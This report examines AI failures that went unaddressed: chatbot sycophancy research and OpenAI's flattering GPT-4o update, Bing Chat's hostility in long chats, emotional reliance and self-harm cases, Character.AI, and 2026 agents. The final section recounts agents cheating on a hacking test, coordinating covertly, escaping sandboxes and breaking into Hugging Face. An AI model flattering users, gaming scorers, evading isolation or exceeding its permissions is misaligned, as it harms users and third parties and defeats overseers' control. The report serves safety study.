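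Perez and colleagues found that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, could be more sycophantic, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). Developers could use their test to track sycophancy from one version to the next, although it was artificial, since few people introduce themselves with a biography and then ask a multiple-choice question. Anthropic had the test more than two years before OpenAI released HH.

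*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user said they liked it or had written it. They also often backed down when a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 was least affected when users suggested a wrong answer, but its accuracy still fell.

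To test whether human judgements were partly to blame, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from which people had picked the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers.

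Developers often use such choices to train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer and scores answers during reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues tested the one behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures are for unusually persuasive answers. Optimising against the preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The study gave OpenAI a good reason to measure sycophancy whenever it changed its rewards, but the company could not use it to predict the effect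 of a particular change.

The closest precedent, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came out in November 2024, five months before the update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them to give in. The model behaved well almost all the time at first, but learned to give that encouragement within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

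Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harm. When 2% of users rewarded the harmful answers, the trained model scored the same as the original on two sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but it backfired in one, where a travel-booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of making them.

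The study used no real people, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters. It trained its models only on user ratings, whereas OpenAI combined ratings with other signals. Williams and colleagues therefore showed that training on ratings could go badly wrong, but not that OpenAI's mixture would. Their finding about the tests does little to excuse OpenAI. The fault in their model did not show with 98% of users, but HH praised people so freely that a joke about cereal revealed the problem. A test that asks for feedback on a user's own bad poem should have a good chance of catching such praise.

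### Do people really reward flattery?

Later research suggests that much sycophancy develops before training on approval. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy had come from the original training text and the sample answers, which the developers choose.

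This is good evidence about where a model's usual level of sycophancy comes from, at least in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about what changed in HH. OpenAI repeated the sample-answer stage for each update, so new sample answers could have contributed, but OpenAI itself pointed to the balance of reward signals. The open models had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, not from thumbs-up ratings by users of a live product.

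It matters whose ratings a developer uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of human choices, and subtracted the share of cases in which people chose the less agreeable answer from the share in which they chose the more agreeable one. The overall gap was small, between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points. But when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the sets diverged:

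| Who chose between the answers | Gap in favour of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|
| Members of the public using Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | +23.4 points |
| Paid workers imagining themselves as the user | +3.4 points |
| Annotators from five countries, in a project on diverse values | −2.3 points |

Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT, because they use the system they rate. They were also by far the most likely to reward agreement when the user needed correcting. This supports OpenAI's diagnosis and suggests that a developer could reduce the problem by collecting ratings from people other than the user in the conversation.

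People also don't always prefer flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. Participants found a version that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. That fits the public mockery of HH better than it fits the A/B test. But people may care more about accuracy when deciding how to invest than when describing an argument with their sister.

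### Why this was a warning not heeded

Of the missed lessons so far, this one best fits the label *not heeded*. OpenAI's staff noticed the hazard, and the people deciding on the release knew that testers had misgivings. The company admitted this and called the launch the wrong decision. With ELIZA and Tay, by contrast, nobody seems to have run the test that would have revealed the problem.

OpenAI's reason for overruling the testers was also weak. It had trained the update partly on whether users liked the model's answers, and then relied on an A/B test that measured the same thing. A good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering, so the test could hardly distinguish the two. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the decision that directly addressed the difference.

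The lesson was also partly *not sought*. A sycophancy test could have turned a vague feeling into a measurement that counted alongside the others. OpenAI was working on such a test. It could have delayed the update for a few days to finish it or to run a published one, and users would still have had a working chatbot.

OpenAI can still fairly claim some ignorance. Its testers hadn't measured how often the model flattered people, the company expected the update to be subtle, and it couldn't calculate from the published research how its particular mixture of rewards would behave. It also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, which made a fault in tone more serious. That defence is only partly convincing, because its employees had been arguing about emotionally vulnerable users since 2020.

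### What OpenAI changed

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose between several default personalities. On 2 May it added promises about how it would approve a release:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Testers' judgement could be enough to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good.
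- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- Announcements would cover small updates too, and would list known limitations.

The best evidence that OpenAI changed its training is its *GPT-5 System Card*, published with its next major model in August 2025. OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the grades as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. By November 2025, users could also choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

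These are large improvements, and the A/B figures come from real conversations. But OpenAI designed the grading and measured the results itself. It also trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy grade, so a low score could mean less flattery or flattery that the grader misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the drop in blatant flattery but warns that such training may eventually make sycophancy subtler and more dangerous.

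Automated grading can introduce its own bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using a grader that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the grader played those values down. They had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and OpenAI's grader had the opposite purpose, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 had the same fault. But developers can't assume that replacing users' ratings with a machine's solves the problem.

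The commercial pressure behind HH continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Outside measurements from 2026 are less encouraging than OpenAI's. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some of the newest, and counted the arguments for and against whatever the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments for than against, and this imbalance showed no significant trend from 2024 onwards. The two OpenAI models in their main experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were on average more one-sided than 73.5% of the others. These results are consistent with the system card, because a model can stop overpraising users and still mostly give them reasons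 to do what they already wanted.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

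In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than without it, even though it favoured the view each person already leaned towards. The more sycophantic version brought them almost no closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected advice from a sycophantic chatbot to drive people further apart.

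Their experiment compared using a chatbot with using none, while the conflict research compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. For some decisions, a flattering model's advice may therefore be better than no advice but worse than a franker model's. The comparison between chatbots is the relevant one for a company choosing between two versions of its chatbot, as OpenAI was in April 2025, and in both sets of experiments the more sycophantic chatbot did worse.

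## Long conversations and emotional reliance: Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Character.AI

The experiments on sycophancy mostly measured what people did after one conversation with a chatbot, but some ChatGPT users kept a conversation going for weeks. In spring 2025 ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The exchange ran to a million words, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed it.

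A good score on an offline evaluation is weak evidence of how a model will behave after weeks of conversation. Microsoft learned this in February 2023 from Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model.

### How a long conversation changes a chatbot

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies, so each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software gives the model the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, up to a size limit. Suppose the instructions take up 1,000 words and each exchange adds 300. When the model answers the first question, nearly all its input comes from the developer. By the fiftieth question, the input includes 14,700 words of earlier conversation, and the developer's share has fallen to about 6%. The developer's influence may not shrink in proportion, but by then most of the model's input is text that no tester has seen.

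Models also tend to continue in the style of what came before, because angry exchanges in their training text usually stay angry for a while. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, wrote on Twitter that in long chats the model became confused about who had said what, so if someone was arguing, it continued the argument. The writer Dan Sinker, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called the result a "hall of mirrors" in which a testy user gets testy replies. The same tendency can make a chatbot affectionate with a lonely user and grandiose with someone who believes he has made a great discovery.

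Developers use safety training to counteract this, giving the model examples of good and bad replies. These examples can cover many of the ways someone might ask a dangerous question in a first message. But the same question can come up in vastly more ways after 200 messages of homework, jokes and confidences. Long examples also cost more to write and grade, so the training covers long conversations thinly.

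Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, a test of single replies would show a 99.9% success rate, but someone who received 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real failures are not independent, because a bad reply stays in the conversation and can make another more likely.

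### Bing Chat's first weeks

Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat in early February 2023. It had built the chatbot to help people search the web by answering questions, citing sources and taking follow-ups. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms before the release.

Some Bing Chat users wanted to talk instead of search. Mollman's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) reports that the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* describes other chats in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, or angrily ended the session when a user questioned its answers.

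Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, reported that 71% of users' ratings of AI answers were thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft attributed this to the model losing track of which question it was answering and to its tendency to reflect the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours. The company wrote that people were also using Bing for "social entertainment", a use it "didn't fully envision".

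Microsoft added that most users would never see the problem, because it took a lot of prompting. Prakash's *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, which gives this some support. The other 10% is not negligible, but if the count included Bing's replies, a 15-message conversation had only seven or eight questions, and fewer than 10% of conversations were long enough to cause trouble.

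Within days Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the model's input. The fix was crude, but it dealt with the cause, because a conversation has little time to drift in five turns. It also interrupted people doing ordinary research. Many users asked for longer chats, and by the end of March Microsoft had raised the limits to 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

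Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but a tester who spent an evening trying to befriend or annoy the chatbot would have had a good chance of discovering it. Parakhin's explanation is more convincing. He wrote that his team had focused on accuracy, security and other known concerns, that most conversations lasted one to three turns, and that it had only recently noticed the drift in longer ones. Microsoft had apparently tested Bing Chat as a search engine, which people seldom ask twenty questions in a row.

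### The complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, about eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta described the fault on Microsoft's support forum. She complained that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot named Sophia. She wrote that when she threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen to her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". It said "I am beyond your feedback" in another reply, which Willison quoted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023).

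Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the chatbot was and asked whether this was a Bing issue, according to Matsakis's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (2023).

Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. A spokesperson said the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020 and had used what it learned in its work on the preview. Parakhin had first tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

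The complaint may have been a better warning about the product Microsoft released in February than the phrase "earlier models" suggests. If two different models turned hostile in the same way, the cause was probably something they shared, such as the way chatbots handle a long argument. Gupta may also have been talking to a recent model. Parakhin wrote that Sydney had changed gradually from a model that Microsoft helped develop to one of OpenAI's, and Microsoft's statement did not identify the version in use that November.

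It is also unclear whether anyone who worked on Bing read the complaint before the launch. The representative's confusion and Parakhin's first tweet suggest that it never reached them. Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, although they closely resemble what users saw in February. A large company's forums attract many strange complaints, and Parakhin's team could not have delayed a product over every one.

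Even so, Microsoft had chosen to test the chatbot on the public in India and Indonesia, and a test is of little use if testers' complaints go to someone who has never heard of the product. The lesson was *not heeded*, because the evidence existed but apparently never reached the people deciding on the release. It was also *not sought*, since Microsoft could have asked its own staff to hold long, hostile conversations, especially after its experience with Tay. The Wall Street Journal later reported a more direct warning. According to its sources, OpenAI told Microsoft early in 2023 that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time, and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

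### Early signs of attachment at OpenAI

Since well before ChatGPT, OpenAI had been debating emotional reliance, meaning a user's potentially harmful dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company. In 2020 the app Replika was using OpenAI's language model to provide artificial friends, and many users fell in love with them. Adler told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on social media that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

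Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought it was too risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

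ELIZA's users showed in the 1960s that people could become involved with a program they knew was a machine. OpenAI saw this too in 2024 while testing GPT-4o's voice mode. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that some testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI judged that these remarks seemed benign but called for research over longer periods. That was a reasonable response to a few remarks, but OpenAI released the voice mode before doing the research.

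### What the March 2025 studies found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies in March 2025. One examined how people were already using ChatGPT, and the other assigned volunteers to use it in particular ways.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had a language model check more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as seeking support or using pet names. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. They also compared randomly chosen users of the voice mode with its heaviest users, defined as anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day, and received 4,076 survey replies.

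Even among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most hardly ever triggered most of the cues. But the tenth of users who triggered each cue most did so regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore hide the people most likely to be attached to the chatbot. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Over the following weeks, most people's emotional use stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

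The experiment ran for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. This made nine groups, and everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study. The main results were:

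- On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but also socialised slightly less with other people.
- Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.
- For a given amount of use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group, but this advantage disappeared with heavy use.
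- Personal conversations went with more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on topics the participants chose.

The amount of use turned out to matter more than the humanlike voice, which the researchers had suspected. This result reduced concern about the voice and raised concern about heavy use, but the evidence on heavy use is weaker because participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that something else, such as the holidays, caused the average fall in loneliness.

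The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting severe harm. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, whereas some of the people who later came to harm were talking to ChatGPT for hours. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 981 people would include fewer than one such user on average. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes that both studies excluded users who reported being under 18, so they provided no evidence about minors.

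### Adam Raine and the August admission

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and in its last messages it gave him information that OpenAI had trained it to withhold. He died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

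By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. The two reporters had also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the chatbot sometimes responded very badly to people in danger, but not how often it did so or what would have happened to the same people without it.

Standard tests had shown no sign of such a failure. OpenAI's system card lists a perfect score for GPT-4o on its test of self-harm requests, both typed and spoken. More than 100 outside red teamers also tried the model. The later rounds used conversations of several turns, but these were still far shorter than ones that go on for weeks.

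OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material among its users, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Company leaders first noticed something odd in March 2025, when people began emailing them about revelations from ChatGPT.

In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) conceded that the company had "learned over time" that safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its rules.

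OpenAI could have learned this from Bing Chat two and a half years earlier. Bing insulted people, whereas ChatGPT agreed with them too readily, but Microsoft had publicly blamed long conversations for Bing's behavior, and Bing ran on OpenAI's technology. The episode had also started a discussion inside OpenAI about whether such models might manipulate people. OpenAI did not adopt Microsoft's remedy of limiting conversation length, and there were reasons not to, since people also use long conversations to write software or revise a book. But it could have tested how ChatGPT answered questions about self-harm at the end of long conversations, which would not have affected users. This part of the lesson therefore counts as *not sought*.

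### Counting people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. The last column of this table assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure current at the time:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
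| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the numbers together would count them more than once. OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each sign, checking them with clinicians, and using automated tools to analyse a sample of conversations.

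OpenAI acknowledged that rare cases are hard to count this way. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is in the state the tool is meant to detect, and that the tool flags 90% of those users but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. The measured rate would be about 0.07%, seven times the true rate, and only about one flagged user in eight would be a true case. The estimate could also be too low, because people can be delusional or suicidal without typing anything that reveals it. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to such users agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert judgement is an uncertain standard.

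The figures also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would have psychosis or suicidal thoughts even if they didn't use it. To find out whether the chatbot adds to the number, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most of them will never have a crisis, but a constantly agreeable chatbot may affect them most.

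OpenAI's tests from the same month show more about what it could have known earlier. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one test for emotional reliance and another for delusions, psychosis and mania. Neither test existed when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August. When OpenAI later ran them on the 15 August version, the model gave acceptable answers in 51% of the reliance cases and 27% of the mental health cases. An updated version from 3 October scored 98% and 93%.

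The tests used difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, so GPT-5 went wrong less often in ordinary use than the low scores suggest. But OpenAI raised the score from 27% to 93% in less than two months, which suggests that the main obstacle had been the lack of a test, not the difficulty of the problem. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. It also began searching for discussions of self-harm and alerting parents if their children showed signs of planning it.

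Long conversations remained a weakness. In October, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm. That month, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents, and psychiatrists at Stanford University tested GPT-5. They found it much better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but unable to notice a harmful pattern developing over many exchanges.

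OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a further change in May 2026. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. The notes can help when someone mentions suicide in one chat and asks an apparently innocent question in the next, a case Microsoft's turn limit would not have addressed. OpenAI reported that safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

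### Users who valued the attachment

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less validating after the April update and reports of users in crisis. The reaction was foreseeable, because in the survey by Phang and colleagues nine months earlier, heavy users had reported slightly more distress than others at changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality.

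The complaints show that some people were attached to GPT-4o, but not that the attachment had harmed them. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, even after short use, and research suggesting they can help prevent suicide. In their own experiment, participants who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot or using it problematically improved more with the engaging voice than with text, which suggests that a warmer chatbot isn't always worse for vulnerable people.

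The number of people in distress is also a reason to keep the chatbot available to them. If more than a million people a week mention suicidal plans to ChatGPT, ending every such conversation would prevent harmful replies but also cut off people who might have accepted help. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that tested GPT-5, called some of its advice "truly beautifully done". Good replies to people in crisis seldom make the news, so lawsuits and press reports give a lopsided picture of the chatbot's overall effect.

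OpenAI tried to satisfy both groups. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. He also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing a restriction from the Replika period. OpenAI had lowered its estimate of the risk while outside testers were still finding faults in long conversations. It had good evidence that its model now gave better answers on difficult test cases, but little evidence about how a friendlier chatbot would affect a dependent user over a year.

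### Character.AI

Long, emotional conversations were the main attraction of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, so the company could hardly claim that it had not foreseen them. According to figures cited by Fang and colleagues, Character.AI handled 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume, and people spent about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. A company whose product succeeds by holding people's attention has little commercial reason to treat a three-hour conversation as a warning sign.

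Many of Character.AI's users were young. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters. Other families later sued too. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, as well as investigations by American states and foreign regulators. These are allegations, and a court would have to weigh the chatbot's role against everything else in a child's life.

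In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. OpenAI had tried to improve its model's replies and Microsoft had shortened conversations, but Character.AI removed its central feature for all minors, so it no longer had to predict which of their conversations would go wrong. The ban depends on identifying minors, who can lie about their age, and it also took the feature away from teenagers who had not been harmed or had found it comforting.

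The restriction came a year after the first lawsuit over a death. Character.AI may never have studied how its characters affected lonely teenagers, or it may have done so and carried on. Outsiders can't tell which without its internal records. The least plausible explanation is that the evidence was *unobtainable*, since Replika's users had been describing their dependence in public since 2020, and Character.AI could have surveyed its own users at any time.

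Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced that the investment company Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid worth over $32 million. It also announced that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and certain other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the service would continue under owners committed to upholding its safety standards.

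The sale covers about 21 million accounts, and the chats in which people confided in their characters are now a business asset. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the standard contract for bidders left out all nine conditions that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for users' data. The company has since said that the accounts and data of people under 18 will not pass to the buyer. A Delaware court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

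## AI agents: what the incidents of 2026 changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

A chatbot does harm mainly when someone acts on what it writes, but an AI agent acts by itself, so its mistakes can hurt people who have never used it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on their test.

Agents also make it harder to separate testing a system from releasing it. Because developers do not control the internet, a test connected to it is already a deployment, even if no customer has access. It is an unusually dangerous one, because developers switch off many safeguards to measure a model's full hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on isolation to make such tests safe, and the isolation failed in both cases.

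### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had foreseen that its models might become capable of such an attack. On 10 December 2025, it warned that upcoming models might develop working attacks on well-defended systems using undiscovered flaws, according to an article on MEXC. A brief Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025) lists some of the company's precautions, such as training models to respond safely to harmful requests and working with experienced cyber defenders. These would help if a person asked a model to attack someone, but not if the model attacked without being asked.

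In its own tests, OpenAI relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Agents in them could use an internal service that supplied software packages and had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training runs turned this service into a message board in May and also found a way to reach the internet through it. This timeline draws on that post and on the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August:

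| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and its message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the package service and caused an outage | Repaired the service and resumed testing |
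| 8 to 13 July | Built a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Investigated an alert, stopped the test, told Hugging Face and announced the incident |

Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The company first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American laboratory, but the model's restrictions on hacking interfered, so it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026).

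Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Redwood Research adds that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, only about 6% used the message board, and a trial with a few dozen agents might have shown nothing wrong.

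The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to obtain the codes without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating. The most common motive for joining the attack, according to the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

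Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded similar cheating earlier. Even so, some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

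OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on others.

This makes *not heeded* the best label. In late May a team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. On 27 June the evidence reached staff advising on whether to stop the test. A hacking test sometimes sets off security alarms even when nothing is wrong, so their advice is more understandable than it looks in hindsight. But they had also found the message board, which was not supposed to exist.

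In early July, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem by blocking the routes it knew about, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents still had the same training and unsolved tasks, and within two days they found another route.

Another OpenAI model had left its sandbox. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) came out on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. It describes an internal model that was built to work alone for long periods and told to post a result only on the company's chat system. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the result on a public website.

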